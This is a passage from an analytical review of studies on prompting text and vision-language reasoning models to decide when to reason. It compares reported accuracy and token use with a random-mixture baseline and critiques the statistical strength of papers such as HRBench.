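| Distilled 7B, ellipsis | 64.4 (7,815) | 43.4 (1,496) | 63.6 (7,564) | 63.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, ellipsis | 70.5 (9,053) | 54.7 (2,722) | 70.9 (8,933) | 70.2 |
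| Distilled 7B, reminder | 60.9 (5,114) | 55.4 (1,849) | 59.7 (4,871) | 60.5 |
| Distilled 14B, reminder | 65.4 (4,402) | 59.3 (1,590) | 64.2 (4,450) | None |
| Distilled 32B, reminder | 69.0 (4,521) | 64.6 (1,574) | 67.4 (4,264) | 68.6 |

For the first row, s = (7,453 − 2,528) / (10,633 − 2,528) = 0.61. A system that reasoned on a random 61 percent of questions would be expected to score 0.61 × 48.6 + 0.39 × 37.5 = 44.2 percent. The ellipsis prompt also scored 44.2 percent. With the sentence about difficulty added, the model scored half a point below what random selection would be expected to achieve.

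The first two rows are the most informative because the 1.5B model skipped a lot of reasoning. With the ellipsis prompt, DeepScaleR, a 1.5B distilled model given further reinforcement learning, used 95 percent of its usual tokens, and the two 7B models used 97 and 99 percent. A prompt that barely changes behaviour gives results close to both full reasoning and the coin toss, so those rows are weak evidence of how well the models chose. They do show that the ellipsis loses most of its effect on stronger models. For Skywork, Tu and colleagues attribute this to more deterministic reasoning after its extra training.

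When the formula is applied to each benchmark separately, the 1.5B model with the ellipsis scored 0.5 to 0.8 points below the coin toss on four of the five and 2.1 points above it on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The implied share of questions with reasoning was highest on MATH, the easiest of the five, at 67 percent. That share assumes that the ellipsis doesn't change response length within each mode, but it agrees with the flat curve and doesn't depend on how anyone measured difficulty.

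With the reminder, accuracy was 0.8 and 1.2 points below the coin-toss figures. These gaps are too small to show that the reminder led to worse choices than chance, because Liu, Li and colleagues ran each problem only once and a single AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The 14B model has no coin-toss figure because it used more tokens with the reminder than with full reasoning. It was also less accurate with the reminder.

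One model, a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters, did better with the reminder. Its average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 41.3 percent while tokens fell from 777 to 687. However, almost the whole rise comes from solving one more AIME problem and one more problem from a 60-problem olympiad set. NoThinking also beat full reasoning on this model and used fewer tokens than the reminder.

### Asking for a verdict first

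*Large Reasoning Models Know How to Think Efficiently*, a 2025 workshop paper by Xing, Li and colleagues, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It proposed two methods that need no training. In Pre-judged Reasoning, the model first decides whether a question needs slow thinking, then answers in the chosen mode. The researchers report that this saved up to 26.6 percent of tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 without loss of accuracy. Fallback Reasoning, which judging by its name tries a fast answer first and reasons only if that seems inadequate, saved up to 24.0 percent.

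But the comparison is with slow reasoning, and "up to" refers to the best case. If a model is equally accurate in both modes, choosing between them at random would also preserve accuracy, so we can't judge the savings without knowing the accuracy of fast thinking alone.

Tan and colleagues measured both modes when they ran Pre-judged Reasoning on distilled Qwen models. In their version, they ask the model to return a single field, "require_slow_thinking". They close the thinking block and write the reply up to the field's value, so the model only has to add "true" or "false". Ning and colleagues later gave similar judge-then-solve prompts to models with an official thinking switch.

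They first collected a response to every question in each mode, then used the model's verdict to choose which response to use, so the instruction couldn't change the answers. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA, with coin-toss figures calculated as before. It includes the ten-bin confidence prompt described earlier, with reasoning skipped only when the model chose the top bin.

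| Model and method | Always reasoning | NoThinking | With the method | Coin toss at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Pre-judged Reasoning | 56.9 (8,233) | 44.9 (2,308) | 53.9 (6,694) | 53.8 |
| 1.5B, confidence prompt | 56.9 (8,233) | 44.9 (2,308) | 57.8 (6,440) | 53.3 |
| 7B, Pre-judged Reasoning | 68.2 (7,315) | 52.9 (772) | 65.1 (6,598) | 66.5 |
| 7B, confidence prompt | 68.2 (7,315) | 52.9 (772) | 58.7 (3,715) | 59.8 |

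Pre-judged Reasoning did as well as the coin toss on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. On MATH-500, which both groups used, it reduced the 7B model's token use by 17.5 percent and its accuracy by 3.0 points.

The 7B model did, however, skip reasoning more often on easier math sets: on 37.1 percent of GSM8K problems, 26.6 percent of MATH-500 problems and 6.7 percent of AIME problems. Within each set, it beat the coin toss by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. On GPQA, it scored about 3 points below the coin toss. It skipped reasoning on a fifth of the questions there, even though its accuracy was 47.5 percent with reasoning and 19.2 percent without. The model may have recognised easy-looking mathematics but been unable to identify which individual problems it could solve directly. The prompt also introduces the model as a math problem solver, which is unlikely to have helped on GPQA's science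 questions.

The model ordered the mathematics sets correctly by difficulty, but gained little from this, partly because reasoning on easy problems uses few tokens. Skipping reasoning saved about 1,400 tokens on average on a GSM8K problem and about 13,700 on an AIME problem. Choosing at random when to reason saves most of its tokens on the AIME problems, which this model usually fails even with reasoning.

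The confidence prompt's 4.5-point lead over a coin toss on the 1.5B model is the best result for prompting in these experiments. Tan and colleagues also compared methods that have an adjustable threshold with a random baseline, and all of them beat it at this size. But the confidence prompt's lead comes mainly from AIME 2025, where the model got 12 of 30 problems right with the prompt and would be expected to get between 7 and 8 with a coin toss. Without AIME, the lead is about 0.3 points.

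The result didn't carry over to the 7B model. That model chose the "Almost certain" bin on 60 percent of AIME problems, though its direct answers were right on only 26.7 percent of them. It was about as confident on the much easier GSM8K, where it chose that bin on 72.9 percent of problems. On MATH-500, it skipped reasoning on 76.8 percent of problems and its score fell by 10.4 points.

Tan and colleagues tried two more methods that don't read a model's internal state. One prompted a separate Qwen model to judge whether NoThinking's ready-made thought gave enough support to solve the question. The output was always no, so the system never skipped reasoning. The other method generated three answers with the distilled model and skipped reasoning if they agreed. By the same calculation, this method equalled the coin toss on the 1.5B model and fell 1.2 points below it on the 7B model.

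None of these methods could have saved much on the 32B model. With NoThinking, it averaged 6,335 tokens, more than the 5,690 it used when reasoning normally. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model restarted its reasoning in the reply.

### Where the instruction may have failed

Liu, Li and colleagues blame the models' poor judgment of difficulty. They asked the 7B model to rate questions from 1 to 10 without solving them, then compared the ratings with labels based on each question's benchmark. The ratings matched the labels on 14.9 percent of GSM8K questions, all labeled easy, and 16.7 percent of AIME questions, all labeled hard. Given three categories, the model usually chose "medium".

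Those percentages exaggerate the problem. No question in the test had the label "medium", so a model that tends to choose the middle of the scale gets almost every rating wrong, even if it rates harder questions slightly higher. The labels also reflect difficulty for people rather than for the model. The researchers report that the model also distinguished poorly between questions when it had only two categories, which supports their view better.

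In another experiment, they supplied the judgment of difficulty themselves by writing the opening of the model's reply. For an easy problem, they wrote that the question was simple and called for quick thinking, and for a hard one, that it seemed difficult and called for thorough thinking. This shortened responses much more than the reminder did, especially when the opening matched the problem. So the distilled models could adjust their reasoning when someone else judged the difficulty and wrote that judgment at the start of the reply. With the reminder, the model had to judge the difficulty itself and then follow an instruction in the user's message, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the reminder's weaker effect.

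*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a later study, suggests why such openings matter so much. It looks at when distilled models reason straight through and when they backtrack and check their work. The choice correlated with irrelevant features of the wording rather than with the structure of the problem, and small changes to the first few tokens could switch it. The models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it helped. A model that picks its reasoning style from surface wording would plausibly respond to three dots in much the same way whatever the problem, although choosing a style of reasoning is different from choosing whether to reason.

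A stronger model did benefit from choosing its own method. In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) let four models choose, with no training, from six ways of working on a task. One was to answer freely, another was to reason step by step, and the other four gave the model web search and a tool for running code. GPT-5 scored 67.1 percent when it chose for itself, compared with 61.8 percent when it used the best single method on every task. The three weaker models, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B, scored lower when they chose than when they always answered freely.

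GPT-5's gain is not clear evidence that it can judge difficulty. On GAIA, a benchmark that often requires looking things up, its accuracy was 28 percent when it answered freely and 72 percent with a method that alternates reasoning and tool use. It is often clear from a question's wording that it needs a web search, so GPT-5 could have gained a lot just by noticing which questions needed one. GPT-5 could also reason internally as much as it chose when answering freely, so none of the six options switched reasoning off.

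## What happens when vision-language models are given the same instruction?

In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) told a vision-language model, Qwen-2.5-VL, to reason only on difficult questions, but it still reasoned on practically every question. They used versions of the model with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their paper is mostly about a training method, and they tried the prompt as a simpler alternative to part of it.

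The experiments used three tasks. In CLEVR, the model counts objects in computer-generated scenes. In GeoQA, it solves geometry problems from Chinese middle-school exams, each with a diagram. In AITZ, it sees a phone screen and an instruction, such as to uninstall an app, and chooses the next action.

### An empty thought that the model almost never used

The researchers called their instruction a hybrid prompt. It tells the model to judge whether the question is simple enough to answer directly. If it is, the model should write a thinking block containing only a blank line, then the answer. If the question is difficult, the model should fill the block with reasoning before answering. The prompt's last sentence encourages the model to leave the block empty as long as accuracy doesn't suffer.

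In all its responses during training and testing, the model left the block empty twice on GeoQA and never on AITZ. If the test used the settings that Wang and colleagues list for GeoQA (300 steps with four responses to each question), those two were among at least 1,200 responses. On all three tasks, responses were about as long as with a prompt that always asked for reasoning. The published curves for this comparison are all from the 3B model.

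The researchers used the prompt during reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, so this was not a clean test of prompting alone. But the counts include responses from the very start of training, and the model skipped reasoning no more often then. In another run on AITZ, the researchers offered an extra reward for an empty block, but the model didn't earn it once in the first 100 steps. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, so the extra reward had no empty blocks to reinforce.

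### How much reasoning could it have skipped?

Wang and colleagues also compared answers with and without reasoning on AITZ, using a 3B model they had fine-tuned for the task. They report that 52.1 percent of answers were correct with or without reasoning, and another 14.5 percent were correct only without it. On those figures, a model that always reasons does so unnecessarily on at least half of its steps.

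The accuracies in their appendix make skipping reasoning look worse. The fine-tuned model chose the right type of action 67 percent of the time with reasoning and 39 percent without. These accuracies are inconsistent with the two earlier shares, since a model that is right without reasoning on at least 52.1 percent of steps can't have an accuracy of 39 percent. The shares are therefore doubtful measures of how much reasoning was unnecessary.

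If the appendix is right, reasoning on every step was a sensible policy on AITZ. It raised accuracy by 28 points while using 181 tokens per step instead of 29, or about 540 extra tokens for each additional correct action. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model discussed earlier needed about 28,000. A model that skipped reasoning on the steps where it was useless would still save tokens, but not many per step.

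The hybrid prompt hardly shortened the model's responses on CLEVR either, although skipping the reasoning offered more to gain there. After training with thought dropout, which blanks out the reasoning in some training examples, the 3B model counted correctly 98.5 percent of the time with an average of 28 tokens, compared with 93.5 percent and 227 tokens for a version trained to reason every time. The model could therefore learn to count without a chain of thought.

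### Playing safe, or keeping to a habit?

Wang and colleagues think the model tends to "play it safe" by writing long, detailed reasoning, a habit from earlier training. An experiment on audio questions supports the idea that long reasoning is a habit, but not that the model is playing it safe.

In *Omni-AutoThink*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar instruction to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, images, sound and video. They told it to answer easy questions directly and reason first on hard ones. The model reasoned on 1 percent of the easy questions and 1 percent of the hard ones, up from none with an ordinary prompt. Reasoning would have been the safer choice on the hard questions, where only about a third of its answers were right.

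Yang and colleagues' model reasoned too little and Qwen-2.5-VL reasoned too much, and each behaved much as it did without the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that their model's original training included too few examples of reasoning. Qwen-2.5-VL already wrote hundreds of tokens on a geometry problem before any further training.

With the instruction, the audio model's accuracy fell from 98 to 94 percent on easy questions and rose from 29 to 34 percent on hard ones. The model reasoned on only 1 percent of questions, which can't move accuracy by more than one point, so most of the change must come from the new wording or from chance. The model also may not have lost anything by not reasoning. When Yang and colleagues later trained it by reinforcement learning, a version that was never asked to reason did slightly better than one that was.

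Neither group asked the models for a separate difficulty rating, so the experiments don't show whether the models misjudged the difficulty or judged it correctly but still wrote in their usual format. Qwen-2.5-VL also has no official no-thinking mode, so an empty thinking block was probably unfamiliar output.

A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, was more flexible. In *EVAThink*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave it questions about videos and told it to answer directly when the visual evidence clearly supported an answer, and otherwise to begin with the word "Alright" and reason. Before they trained it, the model gave some responses of each kind, which was the mix they wanted for starting reinforcement learning. The mix doesn't show that the model reasoned on the right questions. The ellipsis prompt also produced both kinds of response from a text model, and the choice had no visible relation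 to difficulty.

### Hard to see, or hard to work out?

A text model can read the whole question before it decides whether to reason, but when a question comes with an image, much of the difficulty may lie in the image. Wang and colleagues give an example from CLEVR in which two images are paired with the same question, "How many items are there in the image?" One image shows three separate objects, while the other is crowded and some objects partly hide others. A model that judged difficulty from the wording would have to treat the two cases alike.

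Visual questions can be hard in two ways. Perceptual difficulty is how hard it is to get the needed facts from the image, for example when a label is small or an object is half hidden. Inferential difficulty is how hard it is to work out the answer from those facts. Reading a blurred street sign is perceptually hard but needs no inference. In a clearly labelled diagram, the facts are easy to see, but finding an angle may take several steps.

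*Video-FLAIR* (2026), a paper on training video models, divides questions in a similar way, using three categories. Perceptual questions can be answered from a single observation. Compositional questions require several observations in sequence, and deliberative questions require going back over the same evidence to choose between competing explanations. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) provides some experimental support for separating perception from the combining of observations. The vision-language models in that study could make the individual visual judgments in a question without explicit reasoning, but they had more trouble combining them.

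Written steps can help a model with inference, but it's less obvious how they would help with perception, since writing more text adds no detail to the image. On the crowded CLEVR image, the version of Qwen-2.5-VL trained to reason every time wrote that it could count six distinct objects, then listed eleven.

Several comparisons point the same way:

- In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), a test of simple visual tasks such as counting circles, an early reasoning version of Gemini did no better than the ordinary one. QVQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 11.65 points below its ordinary counterpart.
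- *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought raised its average by 1.1 percent on a set of vision-centred puzzles. The gains came mainly from puzzles that required deduction or induction. On spotting differences, counting patterns and judging 3D space, reasoning did little or made the answers worse.
- For 12 open models in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking mode added 0.9 points on average. It helped on four tasks, hurt on three and made little difference on six.
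- On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL beat the Instruct versions by 5.6 to 7.9 points in tests by Huang and colleagues. They used fewer than twice as many tokens. These are the same models whose reasoning lowered their scores on reading text in images.

*VisRes Bench* (2025) is an exception. Thinking mode improved every model tested at all three of the benchmark's levels, and the open models were close to random guessing without it. Gains were largest on tasks that required reasoning about a single visual attribute, so many of these puzzles probably need inference as well as sight. This is evidence against a simple rule that visual questions don't need reasoning.

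Video makes the distinction harder to apply, because a model usually receives only a sample of the frames. Wu and colleagues built pairs of videos with the same question and answer, and gave the model 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. The relevant event fills much of the dense version and appears in many frames, while in the sparse version it is a small part of a longer video and appears in few. They kept a pair only if direct answers were less accurate on the sparse version and reasoning recovered at least some of the lost accuracy.

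From 118,200 candidate questions, they obtained about 5,900 such pairs. In 1,760 of these, direct answers were right at least 75 percent of the time on the dense version, and reasoning raised accuracy on the sparse version by at least 50 percentage points. Since they estimated each accuracy from eight responses and kept only large differences, the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller. Even so, the pairs show that the benefit of reasoning can change a lot while the question's wording stays the same.

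They also show that reasoning can still help when the visual evidence is poor. If only a few frames are relevant, a model may still be able to connect the clues it has, but if no frame shows the event, it can only guess. An instruction to reason on "hard" questions doesn't distinguish these cases, so the model has to judge from the frames which one it faces before it has reasoned about them.

Always asking for reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) reports that telling Qwen2.5-VL and the video reasoning model Video-R1 to think before answering lowered their accuracy on several video benchmarks.

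### Reasoning that doesn't finish

On hard-to-read images, a model that chooses to reason may never reach an answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, studied this in Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid reasoning models that accept images. They used the 3,040 illustrated mathematics problems in the MathVision benchmark and allowed up to 32,768 tokens of thinking. The figures below are percentages, and the 4B model's finishing rate is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

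| Model | Direct answer, accuracy | Thinking, accuracy | Thoughts that finished | Accuracy when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.3 | 14.0 | 46.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44.2 | 40.1 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.9 | 68.3 | About 90 | 76.3 |

The two smaller models did worse when they always thought than when they always answered directly. Most of the 2B model's unfinished thoughts hit the token limit while the model was still correcting itself, and a few repeated the same text in a loop. Tan, Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking does worse than direct answering because of the failure to finish rather than faulty deduction.

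That conclusion is only partly convincing. The 62.2 percent comes from problems the model finished, which are probably easier than the rest. When the researchers raised the limit to 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished attempts reached an answer, but fewer than a quarter of those answers were right. Many of these problems resemble the hopeless question in the earlier table.

To find out how much of the trouble came from the images, the researchers used 788 problems from MathVerse, which presents each math problem in several versions, some with the facts in text and others with them in the diagram. The 2B model failed to finish 3.9 percent of its thoughts when the problem was all text, 7.2 percent when it was mostly text and 13.6 percent when everything was in the picture. Between the all-text and all-picture versions, the rate rose from 26.9 to 36.5 percent for the 0.8B model and from 0.6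 to 2.2 percent for the 4B model.

The deduction was the same in every version, so the increase came from reading the diagram. In the stalled thoughts, the model kept returning to crowded labels, right-angle marks and fine grid lines without reading them any more accurately. The instruction to reason when a question is hard suits this case poorly, because the model may correctly judge that the problem is hard for it and still use 30,000 tokens re-examining the diagram.

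A model can also make the opposite mistake and be confident when it has misread a diagram. If it reads a wrong number off an axis, each later step can follow correctly from that number, and the model gives those steps high probability. Tan, Wang and colleagues took eight direct answers to each problem and gave more weight to those the model wrote with more confidence. This beat a simple majority vote by at most 0.6 points. A model that skips reasoning whenever it has high confidence would skip it on many of these misreadings.

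Their own method first collects up to four direct answers from the model, rather than asking it to predict anything. It stops if the answers, weighted by a linear probe, agree strongly enough. Otherwise it starts a single chain of thought, which a second probe can cut off. On the 4B model, 59.9 percent of problems ended at the first stage, and 93.5 percent of those answers were right. Easy visual problems can therefore be recognised quite reliably once the model has tried them a few times. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) describes a similar order for video, in which a trained model answers first and reasons only if its confidence in that answer is low. Both systems rely on an outside program and choose whether to reason after the model has answered, whereas a self-selection prompt requires that choice before there is any answer to check.

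### A model that reasoned on half of the questions

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) found that InternVL3-8B often skipped reasoning. The model wrote a chain of thought for 49.8 percent of 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is present in a photograph. When it skipped reasoning, 13.1 percent of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 6.0 percent when it reasoned.

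The system prompt was in the style used for DeepSeek's R1, which asks for reasoning before the answer. Singal describes no instruction to choose according to difficulty, so the result does not test a self-selection prompt. It looks more like the model was given a general request to reason and complied about half of the time.

The gap also does not show that skipping the chain of thought caused the errors. The model chose which questions to answer with a chain of thought, so the two groups of questions may have differed from the start. For instance, it may have skipped reasoning more often on photographs where an absent object would have fitted the scene. A fair comparison would run every question both with and without a chain of thought.

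The size of the gap also depends on how the errors are counted. There were only 40 wrong "yes" answers, 17 with reasoning and 23 without. The gap in percentages is large partly because the model said "yes" much more often when it reasoned, 284 times compared with about 176. As a share of all questions in each group, wrong "yes" answers were 3.4 percent with reasoning and 4.6 percent without. The usual false-positive rate is the share of absent objects that the model claims to see, and Singal's totals are not enough to determine which group had the higher rate.

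InternVL3 does not appear to have limited direct answers to the cases it was most likely to get right. If it had, its "yes" answers without reasoning should have been unusually reliable, but they were less reliable than its "yes" answers with reasoning.

Singal's results for Qwen3-VL-8B show why the best choice isn't obvious for questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture. The Thinking version wrongly answered "yes" 34 times, compared with 51 times for the Instruct version. But the Thinking version failed to give a clear answer to 22.1 percent of the questions, usually after a chain of thought that didn't reach a conclusion. Its overall accuracy was 71.0 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the Instruct version.

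### Few tests on newer models

Prompt-only tests of larger multimodal models from 2026 are scarce. The experiments above that told a model to choose whether to reason used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the two clearest tests used models from the Qwen2.5 generation. Wang and colleagues note that they hadn't tried their method on much larger models or on closed ones such as GPT-4o.

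Recent papers on selective reasoning in images and video mostly compare a trained model with other trained models and with versions that always or never reason. Huang and colleagues set up their main comparisons this way, and Wu and colleagues did much the same. A third paper called *Learning When to Think* (Lin, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also did so. It reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 94.3 percent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, using an average of 7 words, while the Thinking version scored 95.4 percent using 288. On MathVision, the Instruct version scored 24.4 percent using 396 words, and the Thinking version scored 36.8 percent using 5,775.

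Reasoning added 1.1 points on one benchmark and 12.4 on the other, which leaves plenty of room for a model to choose well when to reason. Adding a self-selection prompt to such a table would have taken little extra work. The result would be informative only if the prompt beat a random mixture of reasoning and direct answers within each benchmark, not just across the two.

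## Do newer models with a thinking switch choose better when instructed?

The models in the 2025 tests had no trained way to skip reasoning. HRBench, published by Ning and colleagues in May 2026, tests whether six hybrid reasoning models can choose when to reason if prompted to, and its main result is positive. On Qwen3.5-9B, a self-selection prompt beat constant thinking on all five benchmarks and used 24 percent fewer tokens. None of the 2025 prompts did nearly as well. But most of the gain on this model probably didn't come from choosing well when to reason.

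### Six models and two prompts

The six models range in size from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, with 1.1 trillion. Between them are Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models have an on/off switch for thinking, gpt-oss has three effort levels, and Seed-OSS takes a token budget. The benchmarks are MATH-500 and AIME 2025 for math, GPQA for science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces for programming.

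The self-selection prompt for Qwen3.5 tells the model to assess the problem before solving it. The model should leave its thinking block empty or nearly empty and answer directly if the problem is simple, note only the key observations if it is medium, and reason step by step if it is complex. The user's message repeats the request: "Decide whether it requires deep thinking or a direct answer." The gpt-oss version tells the model to adjust its own effort level, and the Seed-OSS version suggests budgets from zero tokens for simple problems to 4,096 or more for complex ones.

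In judge-then-solve, the first call describes the model as "a problem difficulty classifier". Thinking is off or at low effort for this call, and the model has at most 256 tokens to choose full thinking, no thinking or a limited budget (for gpt-oss, high, low or medium effort, respectively). If the script can't parse the choice, it uses full thinking.

### The result on Qwen3.5-9B

The table gives accuracy in percent, then average tokens in thousands. The last column gives coin-toss figures for each benchmark, calculated from the published averages with the random-mixture formula. These figures don't appear in HRBench.

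| Benchmark (questions) | Always thinking | No-thinking mode | Self-selection | Tokens saved | Coin toss at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 85.0 (9.1) | 86.8 (1.7) | 85.4 (6.5) | 29% | 85.6 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 70.0 (23.1) | 53.3 (12.8) | 80.0 (20.2) | 13% | 65.3 |
| GPQA (198) | 54.5 (15.9) | 53.0 (3.1) | 63.1 (12.2) | 23% | 54.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (167) | 21.6 (16.1) | 35.9 (5.0) | 29.9 (11.7) | 27% | 27.3 |
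| Codeforces (366) | 23.5 (17.6) | 32.8 (4.8) | 29.5 (11.2) | 36% | 28.2 |

Self-selection is more accurate than always thinking in every row, but on MATH-500 and both programming sets it is less accurate than never thinking, which also uses less than half as many tokens. Those three sets contain 1,033 of the 1,261 questions. The percentages convert to 676 correct answers with always thinking, 734 with self-selection and 735 with never thinking. Never thinking used little more than a third as many tokens per question as self-selection.

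Self-selection looks better in HRBench's own averages because they weight each benchmark equally, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems. The 10-point gain on AIME comes from solving three more problems, 24 instead of 21, in a single run. Even if the model still solved all of the original 21 with the prompt, three changed results would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

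HRBench's printed averages for Qwen3.5-9B are also 10 points too low, including the 51.4 and 47.6 percent quoted earlier for a fixed budget and self-selection. For example, the five scores for constant thinking average 50.9 percent, but HRBench gives 40.9. The error is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the differences between methods. HRBench doesn't give scores by benchmark for the other five models, so their averages can't be checked this way.

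### Did effort follow difficulty?

Ning and colleagues attribute the result to the prompt leading the model to reason in proportion to difficulty. The token savings only partly fit this explanation. They were smallest on AIME but largest on Codeforces, where the model's accuracy in no-thinking mode was lowest. On MATH-500, by far the easiest set for the model, it still used 6,500 tokens per problem, nearly four times as many as in no-thinking mode, where it did slightly better.

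The savings correspond somewhat better to how much reasoning helped. The prompt saved 13 and 23 percent of tokens on AIME and GPQA, where thinking raised accuracy, and 27 to 36 percent on the other three sets, where thinking lowered it. But five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and the model may only have distinguished programming from mathematics.

Qwen3.5-9B also used far more tokens on AIME than on MATH-500 when thinking was always on. Budget-Guidance, the method mentioned earlier, sets the same token budget for every question. With it, the model used 6,500 tokens on a typical MATH-500 problem and 19,300 on an AIME problem, almost the same as the 6,500 and 20,200 with self-selection.

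A breakdown by difficulty within each benchmark would be a better test. Ning and colleagues had the data for one, because they labelled each response as "think" if its thinking block had more than 100 tokens and "nothink" if it had fewer than 10. But they don't report how often self-selection produced each label, overall or by difficulty. *When2Think* (2026) reports such a breakdown for a model trained to choose. On MATH-500, the share of the model's responses with thinking rose steadily from about 0.2 on the easiest problems to over 0.7 on the hardest. When the AutoThink researchers plotted the same kind of curve for their prompts, it was flat.

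In HRBench's test of the judge-then-solve method, the judge sent about 60 percent of MATH-500 problems to no-thinking mode. If those problems used the usual 1,700 tokens each, the rest must have averaged about 13,000, well above the 9,100 for a typical problem with full thinking. So the judge probably picked out problems that take longer to solve. This didn't improve accuracy, because thinking didn't help on MATH-500.

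### The other five models

These figures are averages over the five benchmarks, again with coin-toss figures calculated from them. Tokens are in thousands.

| Model | Always thinking | No-thinking mode | Self-selection | Coin toss | Judge-then-solve | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8 (26.6) | 18.7 (14.0) | 13.2 (29.2) | None | 14.0 (24.7) | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 (16.4) | 42.4 (5.5) | 47.6 (12.4) | 41.5 | 44.1 (14.3) | 41.2 |
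| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4 (19.7) | 24.5 (0.8) | 32.9 (4.0) | 26.5 | 29.2 (9.1) | 29.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 (13.5) | 27.0 (0.9) | 46.3 (8.2) | 41.2 | 39.2 (7.4) | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (1.7) | 74.7 (3.3) | None | 68.9 (2.7) | 66.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 (8.9) | 72.3 (2.4) | 80.8 (7.4) | 73.5 | 77.8 (7.4) | 73.5 |

In the paper's results, self-selection gave higher accuracy for fewer tokens only on Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, although the paper describes this benefit as robust. On gpt-oss-20B, the prompt saved 80 percent of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. On Seed-OSS-36B, it saved 39 percent but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. On DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised accuracy by 7.3 points but used slightly more tokens than constant thinking.

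On Qwen3.5-2B, the prompt raised token use by 10 percent, to an average of 29,200 per question under a limit of 32,768. At least 70 percent of responses must have exceeded 20,000 tokens to produce that average. The developers warn, in notes reproduced by Zh-Lynn in *Qwen3.5 2B*, that this model gets stuck in thinking loops more often than the larger models in its family and may never finish. They leave thinking off by default, which was the better setting here because no-thinking mode was 5.5 points more accurate than self-selection and used less than half as many tokens.

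Self-selection beat the coin toss by 6.1 points on Qwen3.5-9B, 6.4 on gpt-oss-20B, 5.1 on Seed-OSS-36B and 7.3 on Kimi-K2.5, the four models where a comparison is possible. The 2025 prompts mostly matched the coin toss or did slightly worse. Leads this large would be good evidence that the models selected well if the new prompt did nothing except select a mode.

### Better choices or better answers?

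The prompt can also change how the model answers once it has started, and in HRBench that effect is large. Budget-Guidance states a budget of 512 tokens in the system prompt, without asking the model to choose anything. The model used 12,400 tokens on average, the same as with self-selection. Its average score was about 10 points above the coin toss and 3.8 above self-selection. It did better than self-selection on every benchmark except AIME, where it solved two fewer problems.

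The effect of wording is clearest on GPQA. Ning and colleagues ran about 20 methods on Qwen3.5-9B. The methods that gave the model written instructions on how to reason, including self-selection, scored between 63 and 70 percent, and all the others scored between 50 and 57. Two of the higher-scoring methods, Sketch-of-Thought and Chain-of-Draft, ran entirely in no-thinking mode, so the model had no mode to choose. Sketch-of-Thought used 3,200 tokens and scored 69.7 percent, and Chain-of-Draft used 3,600 and scored 65.7, while the ordinary no-thinking prompt used 3,100 and scored 53.0. It isn't clear why instructions help so much, though they may lead the model to state its chosen option more clearly. Either way, the instructions could account for self-selection's 9-point lead over the coin toss on GPQA even if the model didn't choose modes well.

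On the programming problems, the likely cause is the cut-offs discussed earlier. S1, another method in the comparison, keeps the prompt wording unchanged but caps thinking at 16,384 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 21.6 to 43.7 percent while average token use rose slightly. A cap is unlikely to improve the reasoning, but it leaves room to write the program. If full thinking often used up the token limit before the model had written its program, any instruction that shortened some of the thinking would raise the score. Self-selection scored 29.9 percent, less than S1.

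HRBench's settings made cut-offs more likely. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition problems, and random sampling with a penalty that reduces endless repetition. HRBench allowed 32,768 tokens and had the model always pick its most probable next token. Qwen reports that the 9B model scores 81.7 percent on GPQA and 65.6 percent on a version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 54.5 and 21.6 percent for full thinking in HRBench. The problem sets and answer checking may differ too, so cut-offs may not explain the whole gap, but HRBench still compared self-selection with a weak full-thinking baseline.

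That leaves AIME, where the lead over the coin toss is between four and five problems, and MATH-500, where there is no lead. Thinking helped a lot only on AIME, so good choices would matter most there, but its 30 problems are too few to show whether the choices were good.

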